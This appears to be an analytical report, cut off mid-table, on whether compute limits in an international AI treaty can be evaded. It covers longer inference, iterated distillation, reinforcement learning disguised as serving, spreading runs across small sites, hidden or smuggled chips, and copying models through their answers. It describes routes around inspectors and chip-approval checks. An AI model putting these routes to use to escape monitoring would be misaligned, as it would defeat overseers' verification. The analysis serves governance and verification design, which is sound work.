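Language models write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A reasoning model may write thousands of them before it answers, correcting its own mistakes. Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that training is like an employee's education, and inference, or running the trained model, is like the time the employee has to do a job. Reasoning lets a model draft, criticize and revise a client's report instead of having to write it in a single pass.

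An operator can also have the model try many times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts and a 99 percent chance in five hundred. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so they do worse. The operator also has to recognize the right answer, which is easy for a program that must pass a test and hard for a business plan.

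Agents combine these methods with tools. They run a program or search the web, look at the result and decide what to do next. A single task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, according to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*.

All of this takes little compute compared with training. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that generating one token takes about the square root of the model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, that is 10^12 FLOP per token, or 10^15 for a thousand-token answer. Spending ten thousand times as much compute on the answer would take 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the training run. Caparelli Piochi writes that an agent's total inference can far exceed the model's training budget. That can be true of everything a popular agent does over several months, but a single task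 with 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each would take only about a twenty-thousandth of the training compute.

### How much training is it worth?

In July 2023, before reasoning models, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much extra inference could make up for less training. They found that the trade-off depended on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | Extra inference per task | Training compute saved |
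|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10–100× | About 10× |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100–1,000× | About 100× |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many parallel attempts | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× |

The first row excludes tasks that depend on specific facts, which a model usually can't work out if it never learned them. The paper reports savings as large as those in the last row only for coding problems and formal mathematical proofs.

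Ord writes that for ordinary tasks, ten times more inference can improve results as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training, and that the gains often flatten after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

Reasoning models have since provided better data. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* finds that 100 times more inference commonly raises a score from about 20 to 80 percent on tests that need a lot of reasoning. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 both improved at about this rate on competition mathematics. Other combinations of model and test improve more slowly or level off below 80 percent.

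Ruiloba Portilla grouped public test results by training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, although he reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. Both ratios are within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most tasks.

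But he counted tokens, and a smaller model does less computation for each one. If the square-root rule held for these models, one trained with a tenth of the compute would use about a third as much computation per token. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only four or five times the computation. So the trade may be better for someone trying to get around a limit than the token counts suggest.

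As models improve, they also need less running to reach a given result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million.

### Could a permitted model match a banned one?

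Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that, by using 10,000 times more inference, performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty could permit the smaller training run but would ban the larger one.

Ruiloba Portilla thinks the argument that running a model for longer gets around a limit on training has weakened. In his data, models with more training did better at any given number of tokens, so the best results needed both long training and long running. The gains from extra tokens also shrank in every half-year he examined. If that continues, a model's training will limit how well it can do, however long it runs.

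His exchange rate roughly agrees with Ord's example, though. If 25 times more tokens make up for a tenfold cut in training, 10,000 times more would make up for a cut of about 700 times, close to Ord's thousandfold difference. They disagree about whether the gains flatten before then.

The gains from running a model for longer may flatten later than Ruiloba Portilla's curves suggest. No score can rise above 100 percent, so part of the flattening may come from the tests. On most of his tests, the number of tokens at which models did best grew over time. He also did not examine repeated attempts, the method that gave Villalobos and Atkinson their largest savings. He acknowledges that this needs more study and that his data are thin.

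Better evidence for a ceiling comes from two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller model. On some easier tests, the smaller model gained as much or more. Longer running may therefore help a small model least on hard problems, which matter most for a treaty. But this comparison uses only two settings for each model.

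DeepSeek-R1 matched the results OpenAI reported for o1, with training compute below the EU's threshold. Caparelli Piochi offers it as a real example of a model getting past a training threshold by reasoning at length. But o1 also reasoned at length, so running longer can't explain how R1 caught up. Better training methods are at least as likely an explanation.

These results suggest that running a model for longer is equivalent to a tenfold to hundredfold increase in training compute on many tasks, and to a larger increase where answers are easy to check. Algorithmic progress uses up a safety margin over several years, but longer running could use up a tenfold margin on the day the treaty takes effect. Negotiators can allow for this by basing the limit on tests in which models run for a long time. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers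 to take inference compute into account. Caparelli Piochi proposes testing each model with the most inference compute its provider allows. Neither measure covers an open-weight model that a user later runs with more compute.

Ord thinks the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training, so he doesn't conclude that governments should drop training thresholds. Ansari agrees that the thresholds remain useful for deciding which models to examine, but not as the only rule.

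### What a cap on chips still limits

Suppose a country's chips can run a million copies of a model at once, each on a different task. If every task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 10,000 tasks at a time. They could instead work on all million tasks at once, but each would take 100 times as long. Either way, a cap on chips limits how widely the country can use the extra capability.

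The owner can give some tasks more computation than others. It could use one percent of those chips to run 100 tasks at the higher level and the rest to run 990,000 ordinary ones. A cap on chips therefore does much more to prevent the automation of millions of jobs than to prevent a laboratory from working on a hundred important problems.

Cost also limits how widely a system that relies on extra inference can be used. Ord imagines a system that would cost a dollar an hour if its ability came from pre-training. If it needed 10,000 times more inference to reach the same ability, it would cost $10,000 an hour, and few employers would use it in place of a person. He thinks governments and safety researchers might then be able to study such systems before they spread.

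That chance may not last long. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a hundredfold difference in cost would disappear in two to three years, and a 10,000-fold difference in four to six. Ruiloba Portilla found a median fall of 73-fold a year in the cost of running a standard set of tests, but his other averages ranged from 27-fold to 32,000-fold, so his data don't give a reliable rate. Part of the decline comes from chips getting cheaper, which would largely stop if chip production halted. The rest comes from smaller models, shorter reasoning and better software, which a cap on chips would not prevent.

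For now, the supply of chips does restrict long-running work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that if current trends continue, a shortage of computing power is likely soon, especially for agents that must keep a lot of text in memory. To get the same effect, a treaty would have to count all the chips rather than limit the size of individual data centers, because operators can spread inference over many sites more easily than they can spread training.

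### A task that needs doing only once

Ord points to people who need excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as learning how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. They don't need to run thousands of copies, so a cap on chips that prevents wide use may not stop them.

MIRI's draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s undeclared. At the rate MIRI assumes, those chips could perform the 10^19 FLOP in the earlier example in about ten minutes. Inference usually uses chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that rate the work would take under two hours if it consisted of attempts that could run in parallel. A single long chain of reasoning would take longer, because the model has to write its tokens one at a time.

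A model can have enough computation and still fail. Villalobos and Atkinson's largest savings depend on answers being easy to check, but someone trying to make a pathogen can check a model's suggestions only by doing laboratory work. The model may also lack the specific knowledge that the task requires. Running a model for longer is more useful for breaking into a computer, because the attacker can test each attempt automatically, often against a copy of the target, and needs only one to work. A cap on chips therefore protects less against a single cyberattack than against most other uses of a long-running model.

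Some research has the same property. A company might use 10,000 times the usual amount of inference compute on one question about training methods. If the answer is good, the company can apply it in every later training run.

### Using the answers to train the next model

Running a model for longer can improve the training data it writes for other models. In mathematics and programming, developers can check the results automatically and keep only the correct ones. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3.

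The process can also repeat, in what researchers call iterated distillation and amplification:

1. Give a model much more computation per task, so that it produces better answers than it normally would. This is amplification.
2. Train a new model to produce those better answers without the extra computation. This is distillation.
3. Amplify the new model in the same way, and continue for as long as the results improve.

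DeepMind used this process to train AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. It started with an untrained network that took a position and estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. DeepMind combined the network with a search program, which ran it thousands of times to look several moves ahead, and had the two together play 25,000 games against themselves. It then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. The improved network guided a better search, which produced better games for the next round.

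After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, which Ord calculates to be about 1,160 rounds, its rating reached 5,185. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final network was rated 3,055, which is still a professional level. Distillation had brought an untrained network to that level, and computation during play added more than 2,000 points.

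Ord thinks something similar might work for language models but is far from sure. The improvement could stop after a few rounds, or each round could require a larger model. It might work only in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. As of October 2025, he knew of no laboratory that had used it successfully on language models, and he saw that as a reason for doubt.

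Ruiloba Portilla finds this argument harder to dismiss than Ord's first one. Developers increasingly train models that are smaller, and on more data, than would make the best use of their training compute. Model size relative to that optimum has fallen by about 42 percent a year. Small models are cheap to run, and the cost of inference is falling quickly, so developers can produce large amounts of high-quality training data for less. He concludes that the conditions for the loop exist, though he can't tell from his data whether anybody is running it. These conditions are weak evidence that anyone is, because a company with millions of customers would want small, cheap models anyway.

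If the loop works, it would weaken both kinds of limit. Distillation would undo some of the protection from a cap on chips, since the new model would give the better answers with the original amount of compute. The loop might not break a training limit at all, depending on what inspectors count. If each round takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, including the inference that produces the data, ten rounds would take 2 × 10^24, twice MIRI's limit. But if the developer starts a new model each time and inspectors count each model separately, every round is legal. To prevent this, the treaty would have to add each model's total to that of any model trained on its outputs.

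Ord notes that oversight under the EU's AI Act begins only when a company puts a model on the European market. A company could go through many rounds in private, and governments might not learn how capable its best model had become. A treaty could avoid that delay by applying its limit during the computation.

### When training looks like use

Reinforcement learning makes it harder for inspectors to tell which computation is training. The model tries a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. While the model produces those attempts, the chips run inference, just as they would for a customer.

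In reinforcement learning, the share of computation that looks like ordinary use grows with the number of attempts the model makes for each one it learns from. By the formulas that Villalobos and Atkinson use, learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one. If the model makes thirty attempts for each one it learns from, the attempts take about ten times as much computation as the learning. If inspectors recorded the attempts as ordinary use, the developer could do about eleven times as much reinforcement learning as the limit allowed.

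This mattered little when reinforcement learning was a small part of training. Ord estimates that it added about one percent to the cost of training the first reasoning models. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord believes that reinforcement learning is already near its practical limit, because 10,000 times more of it gives about the same gain as 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replies that he had to read these rates off a few points on charts without numbered axes, and that developers have probably become more efficient since.

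Even a little reinforcement learning can teach a model to make good use of long reasoning. In one case that Ord examined, it let the model benefit from chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. MIRI's draft would let owners of existing models train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. That is one percent of the compute used to pre-train a 10^25 FLOP model, about the share that the first reasoning models needed for reinforcement learning.

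Reinforcement learning is also easier than pre-training to spread over several sites because, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, the machines need to exchange weight updates less often. A group of small data centers that appeared to be serving customers could therefore be part of a single training run.

Inspectors could look for signs of this, such as the same problem appearing thousands of times or new weights arriving at the chips. Barnett's proposed check that chips run only approved models would detect the new weights. A developer could avoid that check by leaving the weights unchanged, saving the outputs and training on them elsewhere later. A billion tokens of text take up only a few gigabytes, so the outputs would fit on a memory stick.

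## What can be done with the chips that already exist, and how long do they last?

If a treaty closed every chip factory tomorrow, the chips already sold would still work and could be used for training, experiments and long-running models. Public data give a fair idea of how many of these chips exist and a less complete picture of where they are. There is much less evidence on how long they will last.

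### The stock and its owners

The best public figures for the world's stock of AI chips come from sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many AI chips the main designers have delivered and converts them to H100-equivalents by comparing peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. By this measure, the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

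| Owner, end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 | 71% |
| CoreWeave, which rents out computing power | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.1 | 6% |
| Others and unknown | 3.4 | 17% |

Koopmanschap and Barten give the total as 20.2 million "chips", but their figures match Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is smaller. The five companies in the first row owned only 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone has about a quarter of the world total, and that three quarters of Google's share is its own TPUs. This concentration would help inspectors, who could account for most of the stock by dealing with five American companies.

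The stock has grown a lot since then. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, it would be a little over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of the total stock nine months earlier. The calculations below use 20 million because the 50 million figure is an extrapolation, but readers can multiply by two and a half for the larger stock.

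Epoch AI used customs records to trace where the chips went. According to its *AI chips*, 72 percent of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself.

Many owners rent out their chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or 30 percent of the stock. The other 70 percent went to running smaller companies' models, selecting posts and advertisements for social media users, and other work.

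Under a ban on new chips, that 70 percent would be a reserve. If the five developers took over all of it, they would have 3.3 times as much computing power as before. That is less than a year of growth at OpenAI's 2025 pace, when its computing power quadrupled. A government could concentrate chips further. If the United States gave all the chips on its territory to one developer, that developer would have about 14.5 million H100-equivalents, more than eight times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

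### What the stock could train

One H100 running 16-bit calculations at 40 percent utilization performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The table shows how many training runs different numbers of chips could complete if they did nothing else.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Runs of 10^24 FLOP | Runs of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (the whole stock) | 2.5 × 10^29 | 250,000 | 2,500 |
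| 200,000 (one percent) | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 13 | One in 8 years |
| 16 | 2 × 10^23 | One in 5 years | One in 500 years |

A ban on new chips does almost nothing by itself to prevent a training run of 10^24 or even 10^26 FLOP. One percent of the existing chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, two and a half times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, every two weeks. Estimates of the number of chips are uncertain by much more than one percent, since most of Epoch AI's sales figures could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. To prevent runs of this size, the parties have to control how owners use the chips they already have.

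MIRI gives a figure of two years for 16 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP. The last row of the table gives a longer time because MIRI assumes the chips run day and night at their full rated speed on 16-bit numbers, which no real training run comes close to. At 40 percent of the rated speed, the chips would need five years.

Using 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would shorten the run to two and a half years. MIRI's estimate of two years is therefore cautious, which makes sense for deciding which clusters can go undeclared.

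### Agreeing on a starting count

A treaty that bans new chips has to start with an agreed count of the existing ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how governments could do this with existing technology. Each government declares its chips, foreign inspectors visit the data centers to count them, and security cameras are then used to check that none leave. A more technical method would verify each chip's location, for example by measuring how quickly it responds to servers in different parts of the world. But that suits new chips better, because an existing chip would need a second processor beside it, and a spy who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

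Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors also track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. But a mistake in that first count can last as long as the chips do.

Inspectors could check a government's declaration against sales, which outsiders can estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data describes how it does this for Nvidia: it takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing, divides it among chip models, and then divides each share by an estimated price. The results are close, but not close enough to verify a treaty. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The 460,000 Blackwells missing from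 its estimate have the computing power of more than a million H100s, enough for well over 100 training runs of 10^26 FLOP a year.

Inspectors with access to Nvidia's shipping records would not have to guess at prices, but they would still have to follow each chip past its first buyer, often a company that assembles servers and sells them on. They would also have to look outside working data centers. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data, and CoreWeave probably had tens of thousands of chips it had bought but not yet installed. A treaty must say whether such chips count as existing or new.

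Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia. Chinese buyers have legally bought about 400,000 from Nvidia since 2022, so they may well have more smuggled Nvidia chips than legal ones. Including smuggled chips raises Chinese companies' share of the world stock from under 6 percent to between 7 and 13 percent, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of 10 percent from customs records.

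Customs records can also show roughly where chips disappear. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, but inspectors can't use it to identify the buildings where the servers ended up. The people who know have a strong reason to keep quiet, because declaring the chips could expose their suppliers to prosecution and lead to demands to return the chips. The parties might get a more honest count if they agreed to an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. Even the low estimate of 300,000 chips would be enough for nearly 40 training runs a year of 10^26 FLOP each.

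A government may know that a rival's military owns certain chips and still be unable to inspect them. The rival could declare how many chips it has without saying where they are, and the government could compare that total with sales data. But if the sales data could be wrong by a million H100-equivalents, the comparison can't reveal a secret military cluster of 100,000.

### Buying before the deadline

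If a treaty lets everyone keep the chips they have, each party will want to get more before it takes effect. Even without stockpiling, the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 8 percent a month. In the one or two years that MIRI allows for an agreement to come into force, the stock would grow to between 2.5 and 6 times its original size.

Panic buying by a government would, at least at first, mostly take chips from other buyers rather than increase the total number, because chips are already scarce. Negotiators could still reduce the incentive to rush by basing each party's allowance on the chips it held on a date before the talks, or by limiting shipments while they negotiate.

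If every declared chip brings inspectors, governments have a reason to declare too few. But a treaty that lets them replace whatever they declared gives them a reason to overstate their stock by including broken chips and chips that never existed. Inspectors would therefore have to look for undeclared chips and check that declared ones are real and working.

### Broken, outdated or written off

Estimates of how long AI chips last often mix up when chips break down, when better chips replace them, and when companies finish writing them off. The write-off date is the least useful of these for a treaty. A company that buys a chip for $25,000 and writes it off over five years records a cost of $5,000 a year. In the sixth year the chip is worth nothing in the company's accounts, but it can still compute as fast as before.

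Owners also retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity and space. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's AI chips at three to six years but notes elsewhere that the figure is controversial. How long chips stay in use also depends on the market. CoreWeave doesn't publish its retirements, so Epoch AI's model relies on assumptions about them. It assumes that the company retired about half its 2022 fleet, a mix of older and weaker chips, during 2023, when it was installing H100s, and that it will retire nothing in 2026, because customers still want the older chips. The 2026 assumption is closer to what would happen under a ban.

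Breakdowns matter most under a treaty, because a broken chip can't compute no matter what its owner wants. The best-known figures on breakdowns come from Meta's account of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Meta traced 148 of these stops to faulty chips and another 72 to the chips' memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9 percent of its chips a year.

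The real loss was probably lower. Thousands of chips work in step in a large training run, so a fault in one can stop them all, but engineers can sometimes clear the fault by restarting or repairing the machine and then put the chip back to work. But these chips were fairly new, and 54 days of data can't show how often they will fail in their sixth or eighth year.

### How fast the stock would shrink

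If a fraction d of the chips fails for good each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is

(1 − d)^t

| Lost each year | Half remain after | Share left after 5 years | One percent remain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 77% | 90 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 59% | 44 years |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 33% | 21 years |

The last column gives a rough idea of how long a country would have to wait for wear alone to solve the problem. It is not a forecast, because old chips will probably fail faster than new ones. Even if a fifth of the remaining chips failed every year, 6.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed in late 2025 would still work after five years, enough for more than 800 runs of 10^26 FLOP a year.

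The stock would shrink faster if chips last three to six years. It has been doubling about every nine months, so half of all chips are less than nine months old. If every chip stopped working at exactly three years, half the stock would be gone two and a quarter years after a ban. With a six-year lifespan, that would take five and a quarter years.

Those dates would be right only if owners kept retiring chips as they do now. Under a ban, old chips would be worth repairing because no better ones would be for sale. Owners could move working chips out of servers with other faults. They could also buy ordinary parts such as fans and power supplies, which a treaty could hardly ban because other computers need them too.

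Replacement chips are easier to control, and the treaty has to be strict about them. If owners could exchange each failed chip for a new one, the stock would never shrink, and if the new chip could be faster, total computing power would grow. A replacement rule should therefore measure replacements by computing power instead of by number of chips, and require owners to hand over the failed chip before getting the new one.

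Owners can also make their supply of chips last longer by running fewer at a time. Suppose that 10 percent of running chips fail each year and that chips in storage don't age. An owner who runs all of them will have half left after 6.6 years and about a third after ten. An owner who runs half and stores the rest as spares can keep that half running for ten years. Running every chip from the start yields more computation in total, but keeping spares leaves more working chips at the end, which would suit a government preparing to break the treaty later. Stored chips use no electricity and give off no heat, so neither satellites nor power records would reveal them.

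Chip failures would slow a cheat with only 16 chips more. If 10 percent of the working chips failed each year and there were no spares, six or seven would have failed by the end of year five, and the five-year run in the earlier example would take about seven years.

This suggests that a production ban would help mainly by preventing growth in the number of chips. Wear at 10 percent a year would shrink the stock by about a fifth in two years, whereas without a ban, growth at 2.5 times a year would make it about six times as large. To bring the stock down quickly, a treaty would have to require governments to destroy working chips, which MIRI's drafters considered and rejected.

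### Many sites instead of one

Scher and Thiergart expect lawful developers to keep training in a few large data centers, but they expect anyone breaking an agreement to spread a training run over many smaller ones, some of which might have 5,000 chips or fewer. A limit on the size of each site would not prevent this. They would therefore have inspectors track the chips themselves rather than rely on finding secret buildings, and they think inspectors may also have to monitor fairly small data centers.

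Under one proposal, each data center would keep a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. The operator would then have to show that the unchecked chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. If inspectors added up the unchecked hours from every site, splitting a run across sites would no longer hide it. The difficult part is building a computing center that rival governments would both trust with their secrets.

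Another remedy is to make it impractical for groups of chips to train a model together. Chips that train a model across different sites have to exchange large amounts of data, while a chip that answers users sends out only text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only very slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see the operator's code. They would need access to the building to make sure nobody added a faster cable.

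A lower training limit would require smaller groups of chips. At 40 percent utilization, 128 H100s would need about 62 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so slow connections alone would prevent one. The same group could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven and a half months without exchanging data with chips outside the group. To enforce MIRI's limit this way, inspectors would have to make the groups much smaller or also monitor what each one computes.

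## Can a limit on inputs undo a model that has already been trained?

A limit on training does not affect existing models. Chips eventually wear out, but a model's weights last as long as somebody keeps a copy. Governments that later wanted to eliminate a model would have to find every copy, and other developers could still reproduce much of its ability by training new models on its answers.

### Many chips to train, few to run

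A model needs much less hardware to run than to train. One H100 working at the rate MIRI assumes would have needed about 160 years to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI designed the finished model to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, the amount an H100 has.

The strongest open-weight models, including Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are larger, at about a terabyte by Barnett's count. Thirteen H100s could hold a terabyte, but the model also needs memory for the text it is processing, so an operator would more likely use 16. Four of Nvidia's newer B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, would also be enough.

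Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would let owners leave undeclared. That many chips would need years to train a model at MIRI's limit, but they can run one of the best models anyone can download. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters to counter training runs spread over many small sites. A cap well below one terabyte would also make the largest models awkward to run on those clusters. Owners could partly get around it by storing each weight in fewer bits, which shrinks the model but usually lowers its quality. They could also keep some weights in an ordinary computer's memory and wait longer for answers.

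### Proving that a model is gone

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and grades how hard each would be to reverse. He considers it almost impossible to reverse either the development or the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could help build a model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either.

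Ordinary training already produces many copies of a model's weights, because developers keep them on many chips at once and regularly save checkpoints, snapshots that let them resume after a crash. An inspector would have to account for every copy. Barnett adds that tamper-proof logs of the whole run might not be enough, because an attacker can sometimes work out the weights from a chip's physical signals, such as its power use. The developer is in the best position to do this because it controls the building.

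A trained model is harder to eliminate than a missile. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles within about four years, and each side's inspectors watched the other's work. Each missile destroyed left its owner with one fewer, and replacing it would have required a factory. An owner who deletes 999 of a thousand copies of a model can restore them all from the last one. Copying a one-terabyte model over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours.

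Barnett argues mainly that deletion is hard to prove. Even if a government deleted a model, its rival could not be sure and would have to plan for a hidden copy. Public release makes the problem worse, because thousands of people may download the weights. If a developer shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might stop them from spreading further, but would struggle to verify that they had succeeded.

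A model's weights are useless without chips, so governments could in principle regain control by controlling every cluster that could run the model, even if they never found the file. But a cluster of 16 H100s is less than a millionth of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so inspectors would have to account for almost every AI chip in the world, including smuggled and military ones. For a model that anyone can download, "almost impossible" seems a fair description of that task. Inspectors have a better chance if one developer holds the only copies and cooperates, because they know whose chips to watch.

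Supporters of open weights answer that keeping models closed is dangerous too. An open letter quoted by the programmer Simon Willison argues that intruders can breach closed models, and that open ones let many researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards. The first point is right, so governments can't count on a closed model staying closed. But scrutiny by many researchers doesn't help if a model's abilities are themselves the danger, because nobody can recall an open model after researchers discover the problem.

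### What the partial remedies need

If a developer has already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett proposes monitoring how the developer runs its models and watching for attempts to take the weights out. He concedes that someone may have taken them before the monitoring began.

To monitor inference, inspectors or software they trust must see what the chips are doing and recognize forbidden work. Recognizing it is difficult even for a company that runs its own model on its own servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two cases in which researchers in state-supported programs used the company's Claude models to design or alter toxins. The researchers' stated aims were largely medical. Anthropic had designed its biological filters to stop novices from making known weapons, so they let most of the work through, as intended. Anthropic concludes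 that filters can't reliably determine users' intent in such technical fields, so it also wants to check who the users are. But the same report describes companies that reached Claude through thousands of fake accounts.

Alternatively, chips could be made to run only approved models. The hardware might compute a short fingerprint of a model's weights and refuse to run the model if its fingerprint was not on an approved list. Inspectors would not have to read anyone's requests, but they would need hardware that its owner could not tamper with. Barnett says monitoring methods must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. The list would also be long, because any change to the weights changes the fingerprint. Each compressed or further-trained version would need its own approval, and MIRI's draft allows owners to train existing models further.

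If governments trust neither method, Barnett's last resort is to cut power to the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This needs little new technology, but nobody could use those chips, even for harmless models.

Even before a treaty exists, governments could require developers to restrict who can copy their weights and to guard them against theft. These protections would have to start before anyone knew which model would turn out to be dangerous. Good security would not convince a rival that the developer had kept no spare copy, but it could limit the number of parties that hold a model. That would help because two governments that each hold their own model can at least negotiate with each other, while neither can negotiate with an unknown thief.

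### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can't obtain a model's weights may still be able to copy some of its abilities by distillation. Developers collect a strong "teacher" model's answers to many requests and train a "student" model to produce similar ones. The training data may also include the teacher's reasoning, problems it has written, or its grades for the student's attempts. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's text. A distiller who has the weights can also record the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which teaches the student more than the text does.

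A student model learns from the text that a teacher model produces. A worked proof or a record of an agent repairing a program shows the steps, and a student that already has some skill in mathematics or programming can learn to follow them. Facts transfer only if they appear in the teacher's answers, so copying its general knowledge would take far more text. A White House memo of April 2026, described by ASIS International, said of the results only that distilled products may appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost.

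Anthropic thinks reasoning ability transfers more widely. In its own research, distilled models could help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. It also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer, which is plausible because distillers mainly want useful answers, so their training data contains few refusals. But Anthropic published no measurements from these experiments, and it has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT, is a poor guide because its makers had BERT's weights and BERT was much simpler than Claude.

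DeepSeek-V3 gives an idea of how little computing the copying itself can take. Its full training took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, an H100 variant that Nvidia made for China, according to DeepSeek's technical report on the model. DeepSeek pre-trained it on about 14.8 trillion tokens. The table estimates the computing a model of that size would need to learn from the numbers of exchanges that Anthropic reported in February and, for Alibaba alone, in September, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and the same computing per token as in DeepSeek-V3's original training.

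| Exchanges | Tokens | Share of DeepSeek-V3's training | Time on 1,000 chips | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 32 billion | 0.2% | 6 hours | 7 × 10^21 |
| 151 million | 300 billion | 2% | 2.4 days | 7 × 10^22 |

Under MIRI's draft, the smaller run would need no permission, and the larger one would be within the 10^23 FLOP that owners may spend on further training an existing model. But an exchange in which an agent works on a program can be much longer than 2,000 tokens. If each exchange were 20,000 tokens long, the larger run would take 7 × 10^23 FLOP and exceed the limit.

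The student must already be a capable model before it can learn much from the teacher, so these costs come on top of the student's original training. This would not be much of an obstacle under a treaty, since anyone could start from an open-weight model. But imitation alone is unlikely to take the student far beyond the teacher, so distillation would mainly help developers catch up.

If the teacher model were deleted, developers could still train other models on its recorded answers. Three hundred billion tokens of text take up about a terabyte, as much as the weights of a leading open model.

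### The accusations of 2026

US developers have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models on a large scale. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Its September report covered seven Chinese developers.

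| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May–July |
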